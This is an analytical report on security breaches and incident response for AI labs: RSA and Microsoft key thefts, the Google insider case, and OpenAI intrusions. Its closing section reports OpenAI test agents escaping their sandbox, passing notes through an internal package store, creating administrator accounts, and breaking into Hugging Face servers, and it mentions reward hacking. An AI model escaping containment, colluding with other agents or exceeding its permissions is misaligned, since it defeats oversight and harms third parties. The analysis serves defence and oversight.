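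The objection is a strong one in the case of Y-12. In June 2012 a manager there could have pointed to high ratings and a recent assessment that praised the alarm system. Every large site has broken equipment and critical audits, and most never suffer a break-in. Thomas D'Agostino, who headed the agency responsible for Y-12, told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that too many indicators in the reports had hidden the real one, which was Wohlstetter's point. Nobody could reasonably have predicted that three activists would come over the ridge that July.

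The best reply to the charge of hindsight is that the guards didn't need to predict anything. The rule required them to check the cause of every alarm, because a single alarm is such weak evidence of what set it off. An officer who was almost certain it was an animal still had to look through the window. The case for prompt repairs didn't depend on prediction either. Pantex had rated its cameras critical without knowing that the Y-12 break-in would happen, and the operators at Y-12 had complained about their new system a year before it did.

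This reply covers only cheap precautions. Hindsight is a much stronger defence for someone who decided that one ambiguous alarm did not justify an expensive step, such as closing the plant. That is a good reason to judge an organisation by what it can measure on an ordinary night: the share of alarms that someone checks, how long each check takes, and how many days a broken camera stays broken. Y-12 kept a daily list of broken equipment, so it could have worked out the last figure at any time.

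## Stolen master keys: RSA in 2011 and Microsoft in 2023

Someone who steals a digital secret usually copies it and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. At least twice, thieves have copied secrets that each protected many organisations. In 2011 intruders took the secret values used by the login tokens that the security company RSA sold to other firms. By 2023 a hacking group had obtained a key that Microsoft used to confirm its users' identities. Like model weights, both secrets were easy to copy and valuable far beyond the systems that held them.

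### RSA saw the intruders and still lost the secrets

RSA's SecurID is a small device that shows a code which changes every minute or so. The device computes the code from the time and a secret number stored inside it, called a seed. The customer's login server has a copy of the seed and computes the same code, so a match suggests that the person logging in has the device. Users also enter a password or PIN, but a thief who steals only that cannot log in without the code. Someone who has the seed, however, can produce the codes without the device.

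The RSA attack began with a crude email. Schneier's *Details of the RSA Hack* quotes a description of it as a forged message from a job-seeking site, with one line of text asking the recipient to open an attached spreadsheet.

In an open letter to customers on 17 March 2011, RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello, wrote that the company's security systems had identified an attack "in progress" and that RSA had taken "a variety of aggressive measures", but that the attackers had still extracted information about SecurID. He did not give the details that would most help someone writing a playbook for a similar theft: when RSA first noticed the intruders, whether anyone proposed disconnecting the machines that held the seeds, and who could have ordered it.

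They may have had very little time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company stores 30 million seeds in records of 100 bytes each. A connection of 100 megabits per second can transfer all 3 gigabytes in four minutes. Few organisations can notice a transfer, work out what it is and find someone to authorise a shutdown in that time. To stop it, they would need an automatic cut-off or an engineer on duty who already had permission to disconnect the server.

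### What RSA told its customers, and when

Coviello's letter was prompt by the standards of the time, but vague. Silicon UK's *Security Breach Hits RSA’s Secret SecurID Information* noted that neither the letter nor the accompanying filing by EMC, RSA's parent company, specified what the attackers had taken. Mohan (2011), in *RSA Breach Notification*, wrote for a security monitoring centre that outsiders knew only what the letter contained, although RSA had also emailed a similar warning to some customers.

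The letter's most important sentence was RSA's reassurance that it was confident the stolen information did not allow "a successful direct attack" on any SecurID customer, though it could weaken the product "as part of a broader attack". That may have been defensible on a narrow reading, because a thief with the seeds would still need a user's password and would have to work out which seed belonged to whom. But customers couldn't tell from this whether they could still rely on their tokens, which was what they most needed to know.

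According to the Los Angeles Times' *RSA, the security division of EMC, gets hacked* (2011), RSA advised customers to enforce strong password policies, discourage staff from opening suspicious emails and watch how people with access to crucial networks used social media. This is sensible advice for customers whose tokens no longer protect them, since only the password is left. Customers who believed the tokens still worked had much less reason to treat the advice as urgent.

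Lockheed Martin, the American defence contractor, was one of those customers. It reported an attempted intrusion in May, and in June RSA acknowledged in another letter that SecurID had failed to protect Lockheed. *The RSA Laboratories announced that*, a forum repost of an Ars Technica article, cites sources close to RSA who confirmed that the thieves behind the March breach had obtained seeds. It concludes that SecurID offered no more protection against them than an ordinary password. Slashdot's *RSA Admits SecurID Tokens Have Been Compromised* also mentions intrusions at two other military contractors, L-3 Communications and Northrop Grumman, but only Lockheed Martin had confirmed one, and the evidence that the RSA theft led to attacks on the other two was circumstantial.

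RSA then offered to replace tokens on a large scale, nearly three months after its first letter. In March, as Sophos reported, EMC had told investors that it did not expect the breach to have a material impact. In July, EMC put its costs from the breach at $66 million for the second quarter alone. That figure does not include the work customers had to do to hand out new devices to their staff.

RSA had a reason to say little in March, because a detailed account could have helped other attackers or told the thieves how to use what they had. But the thieves presumably knew that they had taken seeds, so withholding that one fact mainly kept it from customers. It is less clear that an earlier admission would have protected Lockheed Martin, since millions of replacement devices take time to make and deliver. Lockheed Martin could at least have added a second check to its most sensitive logins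 while it waited.

### A key that Microsoft stopped replacing

The main account of the Microsoft case is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts, interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft, which cooperated fully. The board attributes the intrusion to Storm-0558, an espionage group with ties to the Chinese state. It adds that industry links the same group to the RSA theft, so the two cases may not be independent.

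The attackers stole a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. When someone logs in to an online service, the service issues a digital pass, called a token, and signs it with a secret key. Other systems check the signature and let the holder in. Anyone who has the key can therefore make passes for any user without knowing a password. This key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in how Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, checked signatures, it also worked for company and government accounts. Together, the key and the flaw gave access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox.

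The usual precaution against such a theft is rotation, which means replacing keys on a schedule so that a stolen one soon stops working. If a company replaces a key every T months and a thief copies it at a random moment, the copy works for T/2 months on average and never for more than T. With monthly rotation, the average is about two weeks. Rotation helps less against a thief who still has access and can take the next key, but it forces the thief to come back and risk being noticed.

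Microsoft had automated key rotation for its business customers but still rotated its consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. It had meant to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys altogether that year, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. Microsoft had no automatic alert to tell the responsible teams how old the active keys were. The 2016 key was still valid in May 2023, when Storm-0558 used it.

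A manager might understandably stop a procedure that had just caused an outage, because the outage did visible harm, whereas the protection from rotation is invisible until somebody steals a key. Pausing for a few weeks to fix the procedure might well have been right. But the pause had no end date and no reminder, much as Y-12 had no limit on how long a patrol could stand in for a broken camera. The better remedy, as in the calculation about needless stops, was to make the protective step easier and less disruptive. Automatic rotation does that, and Microsoft already used it in its other system.

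### The State Department checked an alert that looked routine

The Cyber Safety Review Board credits the US State Department with discovering the intrusion. The department's security team had written a detection rule, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", that used a log of every mailbox access. The team had recorded which applications normally read the department's mail, and the rule flagged departures from that pattern. The rule raised several alerts on 16 June 2023, a day after analysts had noticed other anomalies.

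The activity could have been normal, and the rule had produced false alarms before. The analysts rated the event as only moderate, but they investigated it and contacted Microsoft the same day, a Friday. By the end of the holiday weekend they had found that intruders had accessed six email accounts, including those of staff preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing.

The guards at Y-12 also faced an alarm that had often been false, and one of them silenced it without looking. Another contractor ran the guards' alarm equipment, whereas the State Department's team had designed its own rule, drawing on three years of dealing with odd access to mailboxes, and could adjust it when it misfired. That probably made the team's alerts easier to believe. Checking them also took fairly little effort, since the team could start with records it already had.

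Those records made a large difference to how quickly victims found out. The State Department told the FBI that the intruders had been in its mailboxes from 13 June, so it noticed them within about three days. The Commerce Department learned of its intrusion when Microsoft called on 23 June, and logs later showed that the intruders had first got in on 6 June. The mailbox log came only with a more expensive licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought. Microsoft turned on the logging for Commerce afterwards, but that couldn't recover records of earlier activity. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies stop charging extra for such logs. It also heard that few organisations analysed this log in detail, so free access alone would not have produced more rules like the State Department's.

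### Ten days on the wrong explanation

Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had used stolen passwords or infected devices, which was reasonable because these are by far the more common explanations. But acting on Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent the first two days of its investigation collecting devices from victims. This turned out to be useless.

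On 26 June Microsoft's investigators discovered that the passes had not come from the company's own identity system and were signed with the 2016 key. They worked through the night, and on 27 June, eleven days after the State Department's call, Microsoft gave the incident its highest urgency rating, which brought in its most senior leaders and its board of directors.

The rating system may have contributed to the delay. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that urgency depends on several criteria, including how many customers an incident affects. When a master key is stolen, the first sign may be a handful of odd logins at one customer, and the number of known victims grows only as the investigation proceeds. A better trigger for escalation would be a valid pass that the company never issued, since even one means that someone may have the key. To detect one, a company has to record every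 pass it issues and check the passes it receives against that record. Google rebuilt its identity system to do this as far as possible after a break-in in 2009.

The board's report is inconsistent about when Microsoft disabled the key. Its timeline gives 24 June, but according to its account of the investigation, Microsoft worked out the key's role only on 26 June and then revoked it. Disabling the key worked. Storm-0558 almost immediately turned to phishing, which suggests that it had lost its access. It also kept trying to use the disabled key, which helped the investigators considerably. Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with that key, so every signature made with it came from the intruders, and Microsoft could search its logs for those signatures.

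By then Storm-0558 had accessed mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. These numbers are small for a key that could open almost any mailbox on the service. Microsoft believes the group limited itself to avoid detection, so the small numbers are not evidence that Microsoft's defences worked.

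Notifying the victims was harder than expected because some of them took Microsoft's warnings for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he ignored its link and changed the password directly. A month later, he learned what had happened from the FBI, which eventually notified every account owner it could identify. The Cyber Safety Review Board suggested sending an unmistakable alert to victims' phones, similar to the alerts for missing children. A company can use such a channel only if it has set it up before the breach.

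### A cause that Microsoft never found

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the thieves had obtained the key, ranging from an insider to an adversary with a quantum computer, and assigned teams to test them. Nine months later, the Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft still did not know how or when the theft had happened, and that the logs that might have shown this did not exist.

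On 6 September 2023, Microsoft published a blog post announcing that its technical investigation was over. According to the post, a system that signed passes had crashed in April 2021, and the file recording the crash had included the key. Someone had then moved that file to a less protected network. Storm-0558 had compromised the account of an engineer with access to that network, and Microsoft called this the most probable way the group got the key.

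Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash file containing the key. It told the board so in November, but said it had not decided whether to correct the post. It published a correction on 12 March 2024, more than six months after the original and after repeated questions from the board. Early in the review, Microsoft had argued that the errors were "not material". Its leading hypothesis is still that the key left the protected system through operational mistakes and that the thieves reached it through the engineer's account. That may be right, but customers had reason to care that it was unconfirmed, because if nobody knows how a key got out, nobody can be sure that the same route is closed or that the thieves took no other keys.

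The board recommended that cloud companies log all access to such keys and keep the logs for as long as a key is in use, plus at least two years. The same advice would suit an AI lab. If a lab doesn't record who reads the files that hold its model weights, it may learn of a theft from a copy circulating elsewhere and have no way to find out how it happened.

### What Microsoft has changed

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. Microsoft had announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, during the review. In September 2024 it reported that it now generated, stored and automatically rotated its signing keys in special hardware. TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* contrasted this with the board's criticism that such automation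 had been missing. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) connects these changes directly to Storm-0558 but, with the cause unknown, says only that they help against the methods that Microsoft "suspect[s]" the group used.

The most recent figures specifically about keys come from Microsoft's report of November 2025. By then Microsoft had moved about 95% of the machines that sign passes for business accounts to a more isolated type of computing. One standard piece of software checked more than 94% of those passes within the company, replacing a variety of programs that had made correct checking harder. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) summarises the fourth and latest progress report, which lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. In April 2025 Microsoft reported that none of its 28 objectives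 was finished.

Opinions of the programme differ. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), a member of the board that had criticised Microsoft, wrote that he had seen significant effort to improve the company's foundations. The article *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected Microsoft's boast about the size of the effort, because the company had not halted development of its main products as it had in a security drive 22 years earlier. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) concludes that security foundations last only when a company validates them continuously instead of auditing them occasionally, which fits the history of the 2016 key rather well. All the figures are Microsoft's own, and none of the published percentages shows how many hours it needs to replace a key everywhere without breaking its customers' logins, the number that would matter most in another theft.

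### Noticing, replacing and telling

RSA did better than Microsoft at detection, since its own systems spotted the intruders, but this helped less than one might expect because the intruders still stole the seeds. Microsoft learned of its breach from a customer, yet it cut the intruders off within eleven days of the call. This was mainly because it could replace its secret centrally, while RSA's secrets were sealed inside devices that its customers held. How fast each company could recover depended largely on product design decisions made years before the breach.

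Microsoft was also partly lucky to replace the key quickly. It had not rotated consumer keys for about two years, and the last attempts had contributed to an outage. In June 2023 it had to disable the key, clear stored copies of old approvals from other systems and update software across its services, which took until 3 July. A company that rotates its keys every month regularly practices most of these steps. A company that doesn't could run a drill on a replica system and measure how long it takes for every program to reject the old key.

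Neither company was candid enough. RSA went public before it had a remedy, which took some courage, but it reassured customers, who kept relying on tokens that the thieves could imitate. Microsoft named the stolen key in its first public account on 11 July, then claimed to know more about the theft than it did. It had also delayed contacting CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, because it wanted to be more certain first. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that companies tell customers and the government early what they know and what they don't. A lab could draft such a statement in advance, with blanks for the facts, and decide who must correct it if a fact turns out to be wrong.

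### Why nobody can revoke stolen weights

Revocation worked in both cases because a stolen key or seed is useful only while another system accepts it. Microsoft controlled the systems that checked signatures, so it could make the stolen key useless without knowing who or where the thieves were. RSA's customers could do the same by removing the old seeds from their login servers. Revocation did not recover what the thieves had already used the stolen secrets to take, such as the State Department's 60,000 emails.

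Stolen weights are more like stolen emails than stolen keys, because a copied model runs without anyone's approval. Microsoft could also see Storm-0558 still trying to use the stolen key after it was invalidated. A lab would have no such record, because a model running on someone else's computers leaves no traces in the lab's logs.

Encrypting the weights helps only in part. A thief who copies an encrypted file can't run the model without the decryption key, so the lab must protect the key too. If the thief gets that key later, they can decrypt the stolen copy, even if the lab has since encrypted its own files with a new key. Newer models may gradually reduce the stolen model's commercial value, which is a little like rotating a stolen key, but the stolen model keeps all its capabilities, including any dangerous ones.

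Weights are at least slower to copy than keys. At 100 megabits per second, the rate that would empty the imaginary store of seeds in four minutes, a one-terabyte model takes about 22 hours to copy, while a signing key takes a fraction of a second. An egress limit can stretch the 22 hours to weeks. Microsoft spent ten days on the wrong explanation and could still disable its key afterward. A lab that made the same mistake while its weights were being copied would be left with much weaker options, such as warning governments and preparing for misuse.

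## Theft and intrusion by people at Google and OpenAI

Apart from the leaks at Meta and Mistral that RAND counted, no AI developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. But people have taken or gained access to other sensitive material. A Google engineer copied thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres. In 2023 a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology from a staff discussion forum. In July 2026 three security researchers reached OpenAI's private code before they stopped and told the company.

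### A year of copying that nobody noticed

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files from Google's network to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips, the systems it had built around another supplier's chips, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. None of the trade secrets in the charges were model weights.

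The known size of the theft grew as the case went on. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) listed more than 500 files, and the indictment that replaced it listed more than 1,000. According to The Wire China's trial coverage, prosecutors later put the total at over 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages, including 105 alleged trade secrets. Ding began by taking nearly 600 of the documents in three monthly batches. In the month of the first batch, he had a video call with the head of a Chinese start-up, which soon offered him a job as chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips.

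Google allowed only staff whose work required it to open these documents, used monitoring software to log transfers out of its network, and limited what employees could reach while they were in China. Ding's job required access to the documents, so the first restriction didn't hinder him. The monitoring software relied partly on markings that show who wrote a document and which folder it came from. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that Ding had copied the material in a way that removed these markings.

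The volume of harmless activity also hid Ding. Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads records about six million events a day. At that rate, his thousand or so uploads made up about one event in two million in the year he made them. A detector that caught 99% of such uploads and wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the other events would have raised about 6,000 false alarms a day, and about 1 alert in 2,000 would have been real.

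This kind of theft is easier to detect by counting uploads per person than by examining each upload separately. A single upload to a personal account looks like any other, but Ding uploaded 129 files on the first day alone. A company could list the employees who send the most files to personal accounts each month, and the list would be short enough to review by hand. A limit on outgoing data helps much less against theft of documents than against theft of model weights, because documents are small.

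### Google questioned him and closed the case

On 2 December 2023 Ding, who was in China again, uploaded another batch of files (66, according to The Wire China) to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. Some contained information about employees, so Google's security staff suspected that he was about to change jobs and recruit his colleagues. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said he wanted a record of his own work and wasn't planning to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential material he held, and Fuller closed the case.

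There were other signs that day. The call took place at 9 am in California, which was 1 am in China, and Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that Ding looked dishevelled. An intern also scanned Ding's badge at his office in California that day, as she had on 4 and 6 December, because he had asked her to make it look as though he was there. Google had an alert for conflicts between an employee's badge and login locations, but nobody seems to have followed it up. The intern told the court that colleagues quite often scanned badges for one another after Google ordered staff back to the office. If so, the alert may have had as many innocent causes as the fence alarms at Y-12.

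The best evidence was in Google's own logs, where investigators found the earlier uploads three weeks later when they searched Ding's network history. Fuller didn't know about those uploads when he closed the case. He was checking whether an employee meant to poach colleagues. The 66 files made that a sensible suspicion, but he could investigate it without learning what Ding had uploaded in 2022. Microsoft's investigators similarly lost ten days by first examining the records that fitted the most common explanation.

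Looking further back would have cost little. Suppose an analyst can review two years of one employee's uploads in half a day for $500, and the theft of a company's chip designs costs it $100 million. By the formula for needless stops, the review is worthwhile if the chance of a serious theft is above 1 in 200,000. A company should therefore run this review every time it questions someone about an upload, however convincing the person sounds, and should make it a written rule so that no investigator has to justify the review.

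The review should also come before the interview, since an interview warns the suspect. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December. He therefore downloaded them after signing the statement that he had deleted everything. He may have planned to do this regardless of the interview, but Google had closed the case and left his access in place.

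### An hour to cut his access and a week to call the FBI

Two days after he resigned, Ding tried to open many internal documents, including some he had no permission to see, and this didn't raise an alarm either. Later that night, according to The Wire China, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing a month earlier. (The indictment dates the discovery to "on or about" 29 December.) The tipster's identity isn't public. The event's organisers had published a summary of Zhisuan's business and a biography of Ding the day after his talk.

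Google suspended Ding's network access within about an hour, nineteen months after the first upload, but did not immediately lock his work laptop or block him from the campus. At 7:30 the next morning he entered the campus with a guest badge, and half an hour later he deleted thousands of the copied files from the laptop. Google locked it remotely half an hour after that. The deletion did little harm, because Google had its logs and the FBI later found more than 1,000 of the files in his personal account. If the laptop had held the only evidence, the deletion could have been disastrous. A playbook for insider threats should cut off network, device and building access in a single step.

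Google collected the laptop and his phone on 4 January 2024 and referred the case to the FBI on Friday 5 January. Agents searched his home the next day. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for that Sunday, so he would probably have left if Google had waited until after the weekend. A Google spokesperson said in a statement that the company had "quickly referred the case to law enforcement" (Law360, *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*). A week is quick for working out what thousands of pages contain, but the FBI didn't need the full inventory to start checking flights. A company can agree with the authorities in advance to send a short first notice before it knows how much is missing.

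### A feeble theft that still worked

On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported.

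Ding was also ordered to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, although Miller (2026) gives the fine as $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

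It is unclear how much harm Ding did. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes his lawyer's closing argument that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, and the prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed them to anyone. An expert witness for the defence doubted that anybody could use them to rebuild Google's system or parts of it. However, Google could learn this only through a criminal investigation that began after it had lost control of the files.

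At the sentencing, Chhabria called the theft "systematic" and "brazen". In his August ruling, he had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The second description is more worrying for an AI lab, because Ding relied on an intern to scan his badge and advertised his knowledge of Google's technology on stage, yet was discovered only because a stranger spoke up. An insider backed by an intelligence service would be unlikely to do either. A lab that claims to have reached RAND's SL3, and so to be able to stop a disgruntled employee, should test that claim with staged thefts by trusted employees instead of inferring it from the list of controls.

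### The breach that OpenAI kept to itself

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed the company's technology, and stole details about the design of its AI systems. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024. According to the Times report, as summarised in ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), the hacker is not thought to have obtained training data, algorithms, results or customer data. Digital Trends (2024) noted that the attack did not affect the systems that hold OpenAI's models, which were separate from the forum.

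OpenAI told its staff and board about the intrusion in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI. It said this was because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data, and because it believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and so saw no threat to national security.

The first reason is a fair argument against a public announcement, since the people who would have needed a warning were mostly OpenAI's own employees. It has little bearing on whether to tell the FBI. The second depends on knowing who the hacker was, which is among the hardest things to establish after an intrusion, and the FBI is better placed than a company to check it. OpenAI may have had good evidence, but it hasn't made any public. A sounder rule would base the decision on what an intruder could reach. Staff forums contain the kind of know-how that RAND considers hard to protect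 and impossible to take back, and the information in this one was just as sensitive whether or not the first known thief was working alone.

After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets, the Times reported. According to ITPro, he was concerned that a state such as China could have broken into the same system just as easily.

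OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. It said he had leaked information, and told the Times that his security concerns had not led to his departure. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a planning document with nothing sensitive in it, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He also said OpenAI had told him that it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning because of his memo. OpenAI rejected his description of its security and said it had dealt with the forum breach, and informed the board, before he joined. If that is right, his memo was a criticism of OpenAI's defences in general and can't have been how the board learned of the breach.

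Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the memo and the dismissal records. Even if the company's version is correct, the dispute harms it, because employees who believe a colleague was fired over a security memo will be slower to write the next one. Google's case depended on one person choosing to pass on information.

The lack of confirmed weight thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. OpenAI told its staff about the intrusion but not the public, and the press first reported it fifteen months later. A lab that had lost weights would have stronger reasons to keep quiet, or might not know, just as Google went nineteen months without knowing about a theft.

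### Three researchers inside OpenAI's code

On 18 September 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a small security company, announced that they had broken into OpenAI on 25 July. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) says the researchers work in India. They started from OpenAI's public community forum, a different system from the staff forum of 2023, and used a flaw in the company's login system to take over employees' accounts on ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. CoinGape's *OpenAI Hack* (2026) says those accounts were connected to services including email, the messaging system Slack and the code store GitHub.

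The hackers submitted a harmless proposed change to OpenAI's private code to prove how far they had got. They then stopped and reported the flaws, and say they neither studied nor downloaded the code. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that OpenAI fixed its part within 14 hours and paid them $6,500. The most important missing fact is whether OpenAI's own monitoring had noticed the hackers before they got in touch, because a thief would not have reported the flaws.

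The payment came from OpenAI's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. According to InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026), it covered only the login flaw because the forum software was outside the programme. A company has good reasons to limit what outsiders may attack, particularly software that another firm makes. But these limits also keep honest researchers from testing software that attackers can still target. If a forum shares a login system with employees' accounts, someone at the company needs to test the forum as thoroughly as the accounts.

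The researchers used Claude Opus 5, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, to develop part of the attack. The work took less than 72 hours and, according to InfoCity, cost under $3,000 in model fees. Their founder concluded that work which "once took months can now take days". This is a single case, reported by people who sell security services, and they had an authorised version of the model with fewer restrictions on hacking, which Anthropic would not give an ordinary criminal. But attempts with the previous model, Opus 4.8, had failed, so models may have gained this ability recently and quickly.

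If attacks do become easier, real breaches will become more common and each alert will be more likely to be real. If real breaches became ten times as common, the share of real alerts in the first base-rate example would rise from 1% to about 9%. Staff who learned to doubt alarms when attacks were rarer will then be too sceptical, and may not realise it for some time.

Fixing the flaws within 14 hours was a good response to the report, but the company still has more to do. If three people can find the flaws in three days, someone else may already have found them. The company has to search its logs for earlier use of the same route, back to the day the flaws appeared, and replace any passwords or keys that an intruder could have read. It also has to check the researchers' account of what they accessed or changed.

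### Where the first news arrives

A lab can learn of a breach from a manager, a network alert or a stranger's email. These reports usually go to people with different jobs and powers, and none of them is likely to know everything that happened, so the plan has to bring them together quickly.

The first person to suspect an insider may be a manager or an investigator who mostly deals with misconduct. Most suspects will be innocent, and all of them have rights as employees, so the plan needs to involve a lawyer and someone from personnel from the start, and include a way to examine logs without alerting the suspect or the suspect's friends. It should also name who can authorise this when the suspect is senior or works in security. Whenever an employee with access to weights or research secrets resigns, a lab could automatically review that person's transfers over the past year, so no manager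 would have to accuse anyone. Such a review on 26 December would have shown Google at least roughly the last four months of Ding's main run of uploads.

An outside intrusion usually first shows up in a network alert, and the security team can act on it without worrying about a colleague's reputation. But the team doesn't know who the intruder is or what else they have reached. It therefore needs permission to disconnect systems and to preserve logs before cleanup begins, and a rule for calling the authorities that applies even when the intruder hasn't been identified.

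OpenAI publishes a link to its bounty platform and an email address for reports from outsiders. Many of the messages that such an address attracts are mistaken or exaggerated, which makes it harder for reviewers to recognize the real ones. An urgent title in capital letters probably doesn't make a report more believable to them. Uzonyi's *URGENT* (2026) is a first-hand account of a report to OpenAI about private data leaking between ChatGPT users. He says reviewers reopened the report and then accepted it at the highest priority, with a reward of $2,000.

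A harmless demonstration, like Hacktron's proposed code change, is much easier to check than a claim. A lab can tell researchers in advance what proof it accepts and promise not to sue those who stay within the rules. The lab also needs someone on duty who can wake an engineer, even on weekends, since Hacktron broke in on a Saturday.

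## The warnings before OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents (programs that work through a task step by step with software tools) in an environment without direct internet access. Some of the agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded private code. OpenAI had not told them to do this and did not find out until a week later.

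OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this behaviour more than six weeks before the breach. Almost everything public about those early signs comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and a post from the same day, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). CrowdStrike, a security company working for OpenAI, checked key findings. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the earlier incidents in training, and OpenAI's own investigation, were outside its scope. The account of who knew what in May and June therefore depends on what OpenAI has reported about itself.

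### Notes between agents in May

The trouble began in training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. Agents could install software from Artifactory, an internal store of software packages and one of the few systems they could reach from their isolated environments. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open without internet access. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory but failed. On 12 May another agent, which was missing a different file, left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store gradually became a message board. The agents could do this without hacking because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

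OpenAI does not mention anyone who noticed at the time. By 26 May agents had found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the board. At about the same time "an internal team" saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which team this was, how it interpreted what it saw, whom it told or whether it did anything. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concluded that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the open internet. It is safer to say that one team knew, and that this team may not have known how the agents did it.

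The team could easily have thought it minor. Models often find unintended ways to get a good score, which researchers call reward hacking, and OpenAI describes dealing with it as a constant effort. A researcher who sees strange shortcuts every week will probably treat a new one like the others and patch the task.

Two features should have set this one apart. The agents had crossed a network boundary, which is normally a matter for a security team, and they could pass on what they learned. If one agent in a thousand finds a way out, a thousand isolated agents will produce about one escape, but if that agent can leave instructions for the others, all thousand can escape.

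### The alert of 27 June

By late June OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. On 26 June agents in this test gained administrator access to Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep in the research environment, a systematic attempt to find which network connections would answer. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym agents, which were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

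Unlike the guard at Y-12 who silenced an alarm without looking out of the window, these responders investigated, which makes their decision harder to excuse. It is reasonable to assume that an alert is probably false before anyone has checked it. But after the investigation, the staff knew that this alert was real and that agents supposed to work alone were cooperating and moving through the network. They still had to judge how much that mattered, but they could no longer discount the alert because real breaches are rare.

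Responders also seem to have stopped looking once they had found the source of the sweep. The two new administrator accounts already existed, but responders didn't find signs of an unauthorised account until 5 July. Checking the list of administrators on 27 June would have had a good chance of revealing them, and it is an easy check to make on a service that agents are plainly misusing. On 29 June the agents began running their own code inside Artifactory, and they kept control of it for most of another week.

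Stopping an evaluation also costs much less than stopping a long training run, because staff can run the evaluation again. Suppose, with invented figures, that a day's pause would have cost $50,000 and that agents loose on the internet could do $20 million of damage. By the formula for needless stops, pausing is worthwhile if the chance of such damage is above about 0.25%.

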